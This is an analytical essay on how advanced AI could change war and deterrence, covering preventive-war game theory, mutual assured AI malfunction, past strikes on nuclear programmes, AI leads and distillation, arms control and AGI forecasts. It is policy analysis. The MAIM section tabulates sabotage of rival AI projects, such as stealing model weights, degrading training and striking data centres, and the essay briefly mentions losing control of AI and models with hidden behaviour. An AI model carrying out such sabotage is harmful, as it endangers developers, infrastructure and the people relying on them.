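The prospect of losing soldiers also restrains governments from fighting abroad. Immanuel Kant argued in 1795 that citizens who would have to fight and pay for a war would be slow to agree to one. The political scientist John Mueller found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time casualties rose tenfold. If that pattern held, a war with a hundredth of the casualties would have about 30 points more support at the same stage. Later researchers, including Christopher Gelpi and Peter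 Feaver, argued that people will accept many deaths if they expect to win, so casualties may matter less than Mueller's figures suggest.

Experiments at least partly support Kant's idea. Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky found in 2011 that Americans were less willing to support a war if it would bring back conscription. James Walsh and Marcus Schulzke found in 2015 that people were more willing to support the use of force by drones than by ground troops. The participants were responding to hypothetical wars, and their opinions could change once an enemy hit back.

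Avoiding casualties has already weakened a legal check on the president's power to wage war. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires an American president to end hostilities within 60 days, or 90 in some cases, unless Congress approves them. In 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that its air campaign in Libya didn't count as "hostilities", partly because American forces had suffered no casualties and faced little danger. The Trump administration made a similar argument in 2025 about its strikes on boats that it accused of carrying drugs. With an army of robots, a president could make this argument about a much larger war.

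The effect would be strongest against countries that can't retaliate. A war with a nuclear power would still put the leader's own cities at risk, however few soldiers the leader sent. Losing machines instead of people can also make it easier to stop. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone, and Trump approved a strike in response, then called it off. He said the strike might have killed 150 people, and that this would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

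## Game theory and past strikes on rival weapons programmes

Public opinion may not restrain a leader who believes a rival will soon be able to dominate their country. Such a leader might prefer a war now to a much weaker position later. Game theory helps to show when a preventive attack would make sense, and past strikes on nuclear programmes give some idea of when leaders order one and what they gain.

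### War as a commitment problem

War destroys lives and property, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) explains why they may fail even when each knows exactly how strong the other is. A rising state can offer generous terms today, but it will have little reason to keep to them once it is stronger. A declining state that expects this may fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

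In a simple version of the model, two states divide something worth 1 in every period, such as control of a region. The declining state would win a war with probability p now, but only with probability p′ from the next period on. A war settles the dispute for good and reduces the declining state's payoff by c in every period. That state values each period at d times the one before, where d is less than 1.

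If the declining state attacks now, it can expect (p − c)/(1 − d) in total. If it waits, the most the rising state can offer is the whole stake for this period. After that, the rising state will offer only what its weakened rival could get by fighting, which may be nothing. The declining state therefore attacks if

(p − c)/(1 − d) > 1 + d × max(0, p′ − c)/(1 − d)

Suppose p is 0.5, c is 0.2 and d is 0.9, so attacking is worth 3.0. If the state's chance of winning is about to fall to 0.45, waiting is worth 3.25 and there is peace. If it is about to fall to 0.40, waiting is worth only 2.8 and the state attacks. The state switches from waiting to attacking when its chance is about to fall below roughly 0.42.

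The speed of the decline matters as much as its size. If the declining state's chance of winning fell from 0.5 to 0.45 in one period and to 0.40 in the next, there would be no war, because the rising state could make a large enough concession each time. A fast takeoff is dangerous partly because it would combine several such declines into one period.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions that might lead the United States to race for superintelligence also make a race extremely dangerous. In the model, the danger arises because a decisive military advantage from superintelligence would put p′ close to zero. Waiting would then be worth 1 and attacking 3.0, so a rival that expected such an advantage would have a strong reason to attack before anyone gained it.

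### The effect of nuclear retaliation

In this example, the declining state never attacks if c is 0.4 or more, even if its chance of winning is about to fall to zero. The risk of nuclear retaliation could easily make c that large. If a conventional war would cost 0.1 per period and a nuclear war would add 5, which is five times the value of the thing in dispute, a 6 per cent chance of nuclear war would be enough to bring c to 0.4.

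However, c measures the cost of war relative to what is at stake. If leaders thought their country's survival was at stake, the same nuclear war might add only 1 to c instead of 5, and the chance of it would have to reach 30 per cent to deter them. The threat of retaliation deters an attacker only while the other side's second-strike forces can survive, which most of the technical studies expect them to do.

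The model also treats an attack as a single, decisive war. Tampering with a rival's computers would cost much less but might only delay its AI programme.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to turn to this kind of sabotage. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a regime in which any state that tries to dominate the others through AI can expect them to disable its project. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but the threats work differently. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while under MAIM a state threatens to act first. Their example of an escalation ladder has five rungs:

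| Rung | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing model weights, quietly degrading training, making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Deleting code, cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or their power plants |
| Wider hostilities | Attacks on many data centres, threats against targets unrelated to AI |

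Hendrycks and colleagues claim that MAIM already describes the situation between the AI powers, whether or not they agree to it. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Training runs are also unpredictable enough to hide some tampering. A huge underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

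*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments deliberately keep AI projects vulnerable, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with their cities when they limited missile defences in 1972. It also recommends putting data centres far from cities and allowing inspections, so that rivals can spare those that only serve ordinary customers.

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes deterring, above all, an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research on their successors, because it could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one.

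### Whether the threat would deter anyone

To deter a rival's AI project, a state has to be able to detect it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, note that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually and a government might hide a project or spread it over many sites. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival is running a recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI. If spies would detect a real one 90 per cent of the time and raise a false alarm 10 per cent of the time, an alarm would be right only about 32 per cent of the time, and a government that attacked at every alarm would be wrong about twice as often as it was right.

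A state that can see a rival's AI project may still not try to stop it. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* predicts that China will follow American progress closely, because American projects probably can't keep Chinese spies out. But it notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, so they might see no reason to stop an American project they knew about.

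Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a red line doesn't have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. The comparison is imperfect because a cyberattack that shut down the power grid would be obvious, while an intelligence recursion might look like an AI company's normal work.

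States might also have too little time to respond. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. They reply that most projections give months or years, and that if it would happen faster, states could agree on an earlier red line. An earlier line would be safer, but states would have to threaten sabotage over work that companies regard as normal business.

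*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues that a state that gives up its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well risk sabotage. In the racing game described earlier, a state gets 3 points if neither side races and 4 if it races alone. If its rival sabotages a racer with probability s, and sabotage leaves the racer with 3 points minus some extra harm k, racing is still the better choice when s × (1 + k) is less than 1. When sabotage does no extra harm, the state should race unless it is certain to be stopped. When k is 1, it should race only if the chance of sabotage is below 50 per cent.

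Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does place extra burdens on a state that races. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions and justify harsher action. They also think MAIM would be useful even if a state raced, because the state might choose less risky methods.

A state can raise k by threatening a more violent response, but it may not dare to carry out the threat. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Mazarr fears that each side would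 watch the other with near paranoia and might start a war by mistake.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that such dangers come from racing to superintelligence, and that openly discussing the escalation ladder would reduce them. They may be right that spies and hackers will target AI projects whatever anyone writes about deterrence. But openly promising to attack could still increase the dangers, particularly if each side responded by connecting its AI programme to its military alert system.

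Sabotage can also reverse the lead. If the United States were seven months ahead and a Chinese attack set the American programme back by a year, China would be five months ahead. The United States would then have the same reason to attack China.

### Strikes on nuclear programmes

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Such attacks are probably the best historical evidence on whether sabotage stops a determined state.

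On 7 June 1981 Israel destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad, in an air raid that lost no aircraft. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied Iraqi sources, concluded in 2011 that the raid turned a hesitant effort into a determined secret weapons programme. By the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. A strike can also end a programme. Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria is not known to have rebuilt it.

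The Stuxnet worm probably broke about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant in 2009 and 2010. Iran replaced them within months, but the attack showed that a state can damage a rival's programme without starting a war. It worked partly because Iranian engineers didn't know for some time that anyone was attacking them, so it can't have deterred them during that time.

In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, scientists and commanders, and on 22 June American bombers dropped 14 of their heaviest bunker-busting bombs on Fordow and Natanz. An early American intelligence assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear programme at months, while the Pentagon later said it was up to two years. International inspectors had estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, and after the strikes they couldn't confirm where it was.

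The United States chose not to attack China's bomb programme in 1964. The Kennedy administration had considered an attack and sounded out Moscow about working together, without success. A State Department study in April 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb wouldn't change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of attacking. In September President Johnson's senior advisers said they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack.

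China tested its first nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964. Less than two months earlier, American intelligence had judged a test before the end of the year unlikely. Its analysts had also expected a plutonium bomb, but China used uranium. The United States made both errors despite having photographs of Chinese nuclear sites, which is discouraging for any plan that relies on detecting when a rival is a few months from superintelligence.

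None of these attacks hit a country that already had nuclear weapons. In 1969, when China had only a small arsenal, Soviet officials asked foreign contacts how their governments would react to a strike on China's nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union didn't launch one. This record supports the model's prediction that the threat of nuclear retaliation deters preventive war, though a few cases can't show how leaders would behave if they expected to lose everything by waiting.

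AI projects differ from nuclear programmes in ways that help both attacker and defender. An AI company can keep copies of its model weights in several places, so bombing a data centre would destroy the chips but not necessarily the model. The chips would be harder to replace than Iran's centrifuges, because they depend on a supply chain with very few manufacturers. A sabotaged AI project might therefore restore its model in an hour but need a year or more to replace its computing power.

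### Attacks on data centres

In March 2026 Amazon reported that drone strikes had damaged its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during the American and Israeli war with Iran. The strikes disrupted cloud services in the region. They were part of a wider campaign against Gulf states, and there is no public evidence that they were meant to slow anyone's AI research.

There is also no public evidence that a state has sabotaged a rival's training run. But this is only weak evidence that attacks on the lower rungs of the MAIM ladder haven't happened, because a company might mistake a covert attack for a chip fault, or discover the attack and not announce it.

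The attacks in the Gulf show that large data centres within range are vulnerable to fairly cheap weapons. Striking a data centre in Texas or Inner Mongolia would be much harder and would mean attacking a nuclear power's territory.

### How likely a preventive attack is

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash examine the pressures that could push states towards such an attack. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, place them among the researchers who think preventive conflict least likely, and Hendrycks and colleagues at the opposite extreme. Burdette and Demelash still find that the danger depends heavily on what leaders believe AI can do. Import AI, a newsletter about AI research, saw a dilemma in this result, because explaining to politicians how powerful AI might become could help them prepare but could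 also persuade them that they must attack.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also doubt that preventive war is likely at present, because policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and an attack might not destroy a rival's programme. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless.

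That could change if a rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. They note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis rather than accept a change in the balance of power. They also think an AI race could make a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, more likely to end in war. The other two dangers in their title are that a rival wins the race and that people lose control of the AI. Governments that don't believe in superintelligence are less likely to go to war over it, but they are also less careful about losing control.

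In a collection with colleagues, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that ambiguity about AI is more dangerous than AI's power, because states that can't tell how far a rival has got, or what it intends, tend to assume the worst. She compares this to the years from 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow's deep uncertainty about each other contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that reaching AGI quickly might be safer than a long period of confusion, as long as governments can follow one another's progress through test results, computing use and similar evidence. AGI might then help leaders predict how a rival would react.

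Better information would prevent wars that start from mistakes, but not necessarily the kind Powell described. In the earlier example, a state that is sure its chance of winning will fall to 0.40 attacks. If it thinks 0.40 and 0.45 are equally likely, waiting is worth 3.025 on average, so it does not attack. Clear evidence that a rival was about to pull ahead could therefore start a war that uncertainty would have prevented. Moving faster would also make each period's decline steeper. Kreps's argument is strongest if transparency shows that the rivals are roughly level.

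### Three ways to avert an attack

Karl Mueller of RAND, in the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, groups the ways of preventing an attack on AI development into three strategies. Each changes a different part of the attacker's calculation.

"Protect and preempt" means making an attack less likely to succeed, for example by hiding or strengthening facilities or keeping spare capacity. It can also mean destroying the rival's means of attack first, which could itself start a war. Protection is expensive and slows AI research, and an attacker can look for any remaining weak point.

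"Threaten and respond" discourages attacks by threatening to punish the attacker. Nuclear and conventional forces probably already discourage large strikes on American or Chinese data centres. Small, deniable attacks are harder to deter, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Threatening to attack the rival's AI programme in return may not work, since a state that is losing the race might be glad to see both programmes destroyed.

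"Reassure and reward" makes peace more attractive. Mueller cites Japan, whose leaders started a disastrous war in 1941 because their alternatives looked so bad. Possible rewards include sharing technology and being open about what the AI is for. He warns that a state can't maximise protection and reassurance at once, because a project that nobody can attack may frighten its rivals. He recommends getting better at tracing attacks, which has few such drawbacks, and not exaggerating what AGI could do. AI companies have an incentive to exaggerate, because dramatic claims attract investment.

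Mueller also points out that China might not want to stop American progress. Its leaders might prefer to let the United States spend the money, and then copy the results and put them to use faster.

### Making restraint believable

Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They identify two reasons such a promise might fail. In what they call the power shift problem, a penalty that looks large today, such as a damaged reputation, might be trivial to a country that dominated the world. In the type shift problem, a government might sincerely intend peace, but its successor might not, or its own aims might change as dominance came within reach.

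Some of their proposals, such as public commitments, would increase the penalty for breaking a promise. They doubt that these would be enough on their own, since American voters might not punish a president who gained an advantage by breaking his word to a rival. Other proposals, which they call foreclosure guarantees, would make domination difficult or impossible. Speculative examples include AI systems that degrade automatically and defensive technologies that protect other countries.

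A guarantee wouldn't have to give the declining state very much. In the example with c at 0.2, suppose that state's chance of winning is about to fall to zero, but it is guaranteed a share g of the stake in every later period. Waiting is then worth 1 + 9g, so any share above about 22 per cent is enough to prevent an attack. If the rising state promised half, the declining state would only have to think the promise about 44 per cent likely to be kept. This supports Patell and Guest's view that restraint could work without complete trust, especially if rivals already doubt that AI will bring total superiority.

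Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He would back the promise with good intelligence, steady investment to avoid falling far behind, and "resilience", which means dispersing and protecting AI facilities and preparing society for AI-enabled attacks. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient.

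Mazarr's support for protecting data centres conflicts directly with MAIM, whose supporters want AI projects to stay easy to disable and regard a heavily protected one as a possible bid for dominance. He is confident in this approach because he expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment gives one state total superiority. If he is right, a rival's decline in any one period will probably be too small to justify a war, and protecting data centres is sensible. If progress is sudden, a rival that could no longer sabotage a protected project might see war as the only way left to stop it.

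## Strategic analysis of several AI-armed states

If superintelligence arrives as gradually as Mazarr expects, several states may have superhuman AI at about the same time, with none far enough ahead to dominate the others. This depends partly on how long a lead in AI lasts.

### How long leads in AI last

Leads in AI have so far lasted months. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by four months on average. The gap was 8 points on its Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In an earlier comparison, Epoch AI put the lag at three months. Every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14.

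Open models may trail closed ones by longer than the index suggests. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trailed by about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

Estimates of the American AI lead over China swung widely in 2026. In July, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described Kimi K3, a Chinese model that performed near the frontier and cost 40 per cent less. In early October, The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported that Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 per cent on the LiveBench tests, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models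 may fall behind* estimated a lag of up to nine months. By then, Washington had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad, and American companies had got better at stopping rivals from copying their models.

The choice of test explains some of the disagreement. On LiveBench, DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4. The gap is only 2.3 points, but DeepSeek's model lost 14 per cent more points than Anthropic's did. On the Artificial Analysis index, which had recently changed its mix of tests, the best Chinese model had 47 points in late November and the best American one had 65. A military planner would learn more from a gap measured in months, but leaderboards don't show that directly.

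### Copying through distillation

Chinese companies have probably kept up partly through distillation, in which they train their models on a better model's answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively concludes that, for companies with a tenth of the leaders' computing power, distillation shrinks the disadvantage severalfold but does not remove it. If distillation made each chip four times as useful, for example, a tenfold gap would act like a 2.5-fold one.

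Distillation doesn't need much data. About 4 billion tokens, or word fragments, are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model, and the Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude. But small copies perform much worse than the original. R1 scored 72 per cent on a hard science test, a copy with 32 billion active parameters scored 62 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 34 per cent. An army could therefore copy a rival's model for its headquarters more easily than for its drones, which can carry only small computers.

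Rivals also copy ideas. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. But a company that learned a rival's method on the day a new model came out might still need three months to train its own, while the leader kept improving.

A leading state could stop distillation by keeping its best models to itself. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) proposes placing Pentagon liaisons inside AI companies and giving the armed forces exclusive use of important new capabilities before their public release. But the head start would probably last only months, and American forces usually take years to adopt new technology. Epoch thinks a lead could also grow if the top companies used their best AI to speed up their own research, even if their rivals kept pace in chips.

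### What a lead of months is worth

A short lead matters only if output or weapons double quickly. If two states start with equal industries, a nine-month lead gives the leader 1.7 times its rival's output when output doubles every year, but eight times when it doubles every three months.

It is hard to say how large a lead is enough. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States needs to be and getting no clear answer. Qian thinks the fear of losing shapes policy more than test scores do. No fixed number of months would always be enough, because the value of each month depends on the doubling time.

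### Nuclear deterrence above a changed conventional war

If no state leads in AI for long, the most familiar outcome is that nuclear weapons continue to deter invasions while AI changes the wars that states are still willing to fight. Fearon argues for this view in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, because he doubts that even a huge economic lead from AI would make it safe to invade a nuclear-armed country such as North Korea.

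Nuclear powers could still fight over territory that neither would risk its cities for. Fearon expects early adopters of AI to make gains in such conflicts, as Azerbaijan did with drones in Nagorno-Karabakh. China, for instance, might use better targeting to knock out American bases in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. The United States could reduce that danger by spreading its missiles among submarines, trucks and bombers.

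Fearon guesses that AI would favour defenders once both sides had it, because attackers have to cross open ground where better sensors can see them. This seems even more likely at sea, where ships bound for Taiwan would have to cross about 130 kilometres of water. He also suggests that if both sides had good hackers, generals would be less sure their own systems would work and might be slower to attack. If only one side could clear hackers out of its own networks and disable the other side's, attacking would become much easier.

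This balance would be stable as long as every nuclear power could still retaliate and rivals understood which interests were vital. It could break down if a conventional war accidentally threatened nuclear forces. China's DF-26 missile can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. If an American AI system were destroying dozens of missile trucks a day, Chinese leaders might think a disarming strike had begun.

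### Deterrence through threats to economies and networks

States could also deter each other by threatening to wreck economies and computer networks. Fearon thinks AGI, like nuclear weapons, may provide ways to harm a distant country's people without defeating its army. Mueller, in the same collection, thinks AI may make societies vulnerable enough for something like nuclear deterrence to work. But he warns that the nuclear case may be unique because a few warheads do so much damage.

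Some states already seem to be preparing such threats. In February 2024 American agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, had broken into the networks of energy, water and transport organisations in the United States and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies believed the group wanted to be able to disrupt those services in a crisis.

Access to a rival's network doesn't last the way a missile does. If a state has 20 secret ways into a rival's power grid and the rival closes 10 per cent of them each month, about six will be left after a year. If AI lets the rival close 30 per cent a month, there will probably be none. The state can't show the rival what it has, because the rival would then repair the flaws that allow it in. A government that expects to lose its access soon may be tempted to use it.

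Threats to attack a rival's power grid through its computer networks would work best if both countries depended on similar networks, kept finding new ways into them and could trace attacks. They would fail if one side's AI made its own networks nearly impossible to enter. Such threats therefore look more like a supplement to nuclear deterrence than a replacement for it.

### A fresh crisis with each advance

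In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expects new weapons and defences to "rapidly and repeatedly upend deterrence equilibria". Each breakthrough could then start another crisis, even if the states remained roughly equal over time.

The Cold War had several races like this. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a weaker thermonuclear weapon nine months later. The Soviet Union flew an intercontinental missile in August 1957, about 15 months before an American one flew its full range. The United States began deploying missiles with several separately aimed warheads in 1970, about five years before the Soviet Union had them in service. None of these leads caused a war, partly because the trailing side could still retaliate with its existing weapons.

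The Cold War superpowers had time to adjust to new weapons. Their first talks on limiting strategic arms took two and a half years, from November 1969 to May 1972. If AI made weapons progress ten times faster, the changes of those two and a half years would happen in three months, and negotiators working at the same pace might finish a treaty on weapons that were already obsolete.

The risk of war would add up over frequent crises even if each one was fairly safe. If each crisis had a 2 per cent chance of leading to war, the total risk would be 10 per cent after five crises and 64 per cent after 50.

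Repeated races would be most stable if each advance were small, rivals caught up within months, and nuclear forces survived every step. They would become dangerous if a state thought its rival's next advance would create a permanent lead, because it might then launch a preventive attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise about China reaching AGI first, in which participants wanted the US government to be able to judge quickly whether China's lead would last. Participants' own views on how long it would last affected how seriously they considered responses that could make a crisis worse.

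### Counting AI forces and trusting promises

Rivals would find it hard to tell how strong an AI-run force was. If 10,000 attack drones hit their targets 15 per cent of the time, they would score 1,500 hits. A software update that raised the rate to 75 per cent would increase that to 7,500 hits, but satellite images would still show the same 10,000 drones.

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military AI look alike, and both are part of almost everything a modern state does. Small changes could turn farm drones into scouts, and a crewless cargo ship could carry missiles. Inspectors who examined a country's AI might learn its companies' secrets and its army's weaknesses, whereas inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about the country's tanks.

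AI might help rival states verify agreements about AI. Two rivals could build an AI inspector together, let it read secret files on a sealed computer, have it report only whether the owner was keeping to the agreement, and then erase it. Each side would need to be sure that the other hadn't secretly made the inspector favor one side, and that the files it read were complete. Chips could also report how their owners use them or allow outsiders to switch them off remotely, but they would need careful design to avoid creating new security holes.

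AI could also make some promises more believable. A state could program its drones never to attack a rival's early-warning satellites and let the rival inspect the software. The rival would still need proof that the drones kept running that software after the inspection. Threats also become more credible if a machine carries them out, and Mueller points to the strategist Herman Kahn's imaginary doomsday machine as the extreme case. Such a machine would make retaliation certain, but no person would have a chance to notice a false alarm.

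### A third strong power

Two rivals can agree to have equal arsenals, but three can't all feel safe if each wants to match the other two combined. If A has as many weapons as B and C together, B can match A and C together only if C has none. The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. If China deployed the same number, each country would face 3,100 warheads from the other two.

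A state can deter a nuclear attack without matching its enemy's arsenal, as long as it could still do unacceptable damage after being attacked. But with two enemies, it would need enough surviving weapons to retaliate against one and still deter the other. It would also find anonymous attacks harder to trace, and one enemy could fake an attack by the other.

A well-known puzzle shows why a weaker third power might benefit from a rivalry. Three people take turns shooting until one is left. One always hits, one hits 80 per cent of the time and one hits half the time. The worst shot does best by missing on purpose until one of the others is dead, because the two better shots will aim at each other. With a random starting order, the worst shot survives 52 per cent of the time, the best 30 per cent and the middle one 18 per cent. Real states can make alliances and don't have to shoot, but two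 leading AI powers would have a similar reason to worry that a third would gain from their war.

### States without frontier AI

Most countries won't have their own frontier AI, but they could ally with a country that does. Amodei has proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would use its control of the AI supply chain to gain an advantage. *The Hopium Wars* calls this strategy fundamentally flawed because, it argues, only machines would win an AGI race between the United States and China. A small ally would have little influence over how such a race was run unless it made something the leader needed, as the Netherlands does with chipmaking machines.

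A country can also rely on someone else's AI without an alliance, but the supplier might cut off access in a crisis, much as the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week in March 2025. Nobody can switch off a downloaded model from abroad, so weaker states have a good reason to accept one that is a few months behind. But they would still need chips to run it, it might contain hidden behaviour, and they might get caught in a dispute between great powers. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has warned of sanctions on Chinese models over alleged theft of intellectual property, according to DW.

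Nuclear weapons might look like a cheaper way for a state to protect itself. Polls have found that more than 70 per cent of South Koreans want their country to have its own. Fearon thinks AGI might make nuclear technology, or at least radiological weapons, easier to obtain.

However, AI threatens small arsenals most. In the earlier example, an attacker had only a 13 per cent chance of destroying all 200 of a rival's weapons. If the rival had only 50, the chance would be 61 per cent. The country would also be vulnerable while it was building its first bombs, as the attacks on Iraq, Syria and Iran show. Hidden or mobile launchers could improve its chances, but they would make the nuclear option more expensive.

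### RAND's AGI Rideout strategy

In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it before retaliating, so that leaders don't have to launch at the first warning. Frelinger and Mueller apply this idea to the transition to AGI. They want the United States to make its AI industry hard to cripple and to get better at countering rivals' new AI weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster however AI develops and to leave leaders as many choices as possible, rather than to win the race or slow it down. It especially suits a world of repeated races, because a state that can survive a bad surprise has less reason to attack first.

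The main objection is Mueller's own point that protection is expensive and slows research. If it cut the speed of American AI research by a quarter, the United States would lose three months of progress each year, almost half of a seven-month lead. Private companies own most of the AI industry and might refuse to pay. The strategy also assumes that the United States could recover from a rival's breakthrough, and that assumption would be false if an AI lead could be decisive.

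### Vaynman and Volpe's AI cartel

Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and companies form a cartel that keeps military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Its members might put digital watermarks in military systems, run them on special chips or separate networks, and audit one another. Other countries would have to follow the same rules to buy the members' military AI. Suppliers of nuclear technology already require buyers to accept safeguards in a similar way.

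Policy has separated civilian and military technology before. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways, but they later put the missiles in underground silos and kept the rockets above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart. Companies might join a cartel to avoid losing business, just as the American chemical industry supported the Chemical Weapons Convention when exclusion from regulated markets could have cost it $600 million a year.

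The rocket example also shows the plan's weakness. The superpowers built silos so their missiles would survive an attack, but an AI weapon works just as well without a watermark. A cheating state would leave the watermark off, and detecting this would require the intrusive inspections that the dead zone makes so hard to accept.

Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that a cartel is possible only if cheating in secret would give a state just a small and brief advantage, and if the first state to reach AGI couldn't use it to eliminate its rivals. Six months of hidden work would gain a cheat fairly little if AI capability doubled every year, but the advantage could be overwhelming if it doubled every month. In that case, few governments would trust their rivals enough to join.

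## Expert forecasts of when the military balance could change

Whether rivals have time to agree on a cartel, or on anything else, depends on when advanced AI arrives and when it changes the military balance between great powers. People often merge these two dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi points out that people who argue about AI "timelines" may mean the creation of a system with particular abilities, its first effects on the physical world, or several other things. An invention can take years to have a military effect. Physicists discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and the United States first dropped an atomic bomb on a city in August 1945.

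### When advanced AI might arrive

Four groups have made the best-documented recent forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned its panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, in April and May 2026. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) gives the panel's definition of AGI. AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026) reports the results, which date from December 2024. Nearly two thousand volunteers keep their predictions up to date on the website Metaculus. The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Kokotajlo, published its newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November.

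| Forecasters | What the AI would have to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Replace all the researchers at an AI company and beat a team of the world's best ("superhuman AI researcher") | Probably 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | Outdo top experts at virtually every task, and so automate all white-collar work | 35 to 65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | Pass a set of tests that includes a human-like chat, a school maths exam and a video game | August 2028 |
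| Metaculus, July 2026 | Pass harder tests and control a robot that assembles a complicated model car | October 2032 |
| AI researchers | Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | Beat the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for at most five times the cost of a person | 2050 |
| AI researchers | Be able to automate every occupation | 2098 |

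The dates are medians, except in the AI Futures rows. The 2050 figure also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median panellist gave an 80 per cent chance.

Much of the spread comes from forecasts defining their milestones differently. A superhuman AI researcher has to be good at one job, which it can do entirely on computers, while the later Metaculus milestone requires a working robot. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it, and Lee asks how anyone could grade that in a year's time. The two questions to AI researchers describe nearly the same thing, since a machine that did every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. Yet the answers are 56 years apart, and the researchers who ran the survey can't fully explain why.

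For an army the differences are practical. A superhuman AI researcher might start an intelligence explosion without being able to repair a truck.

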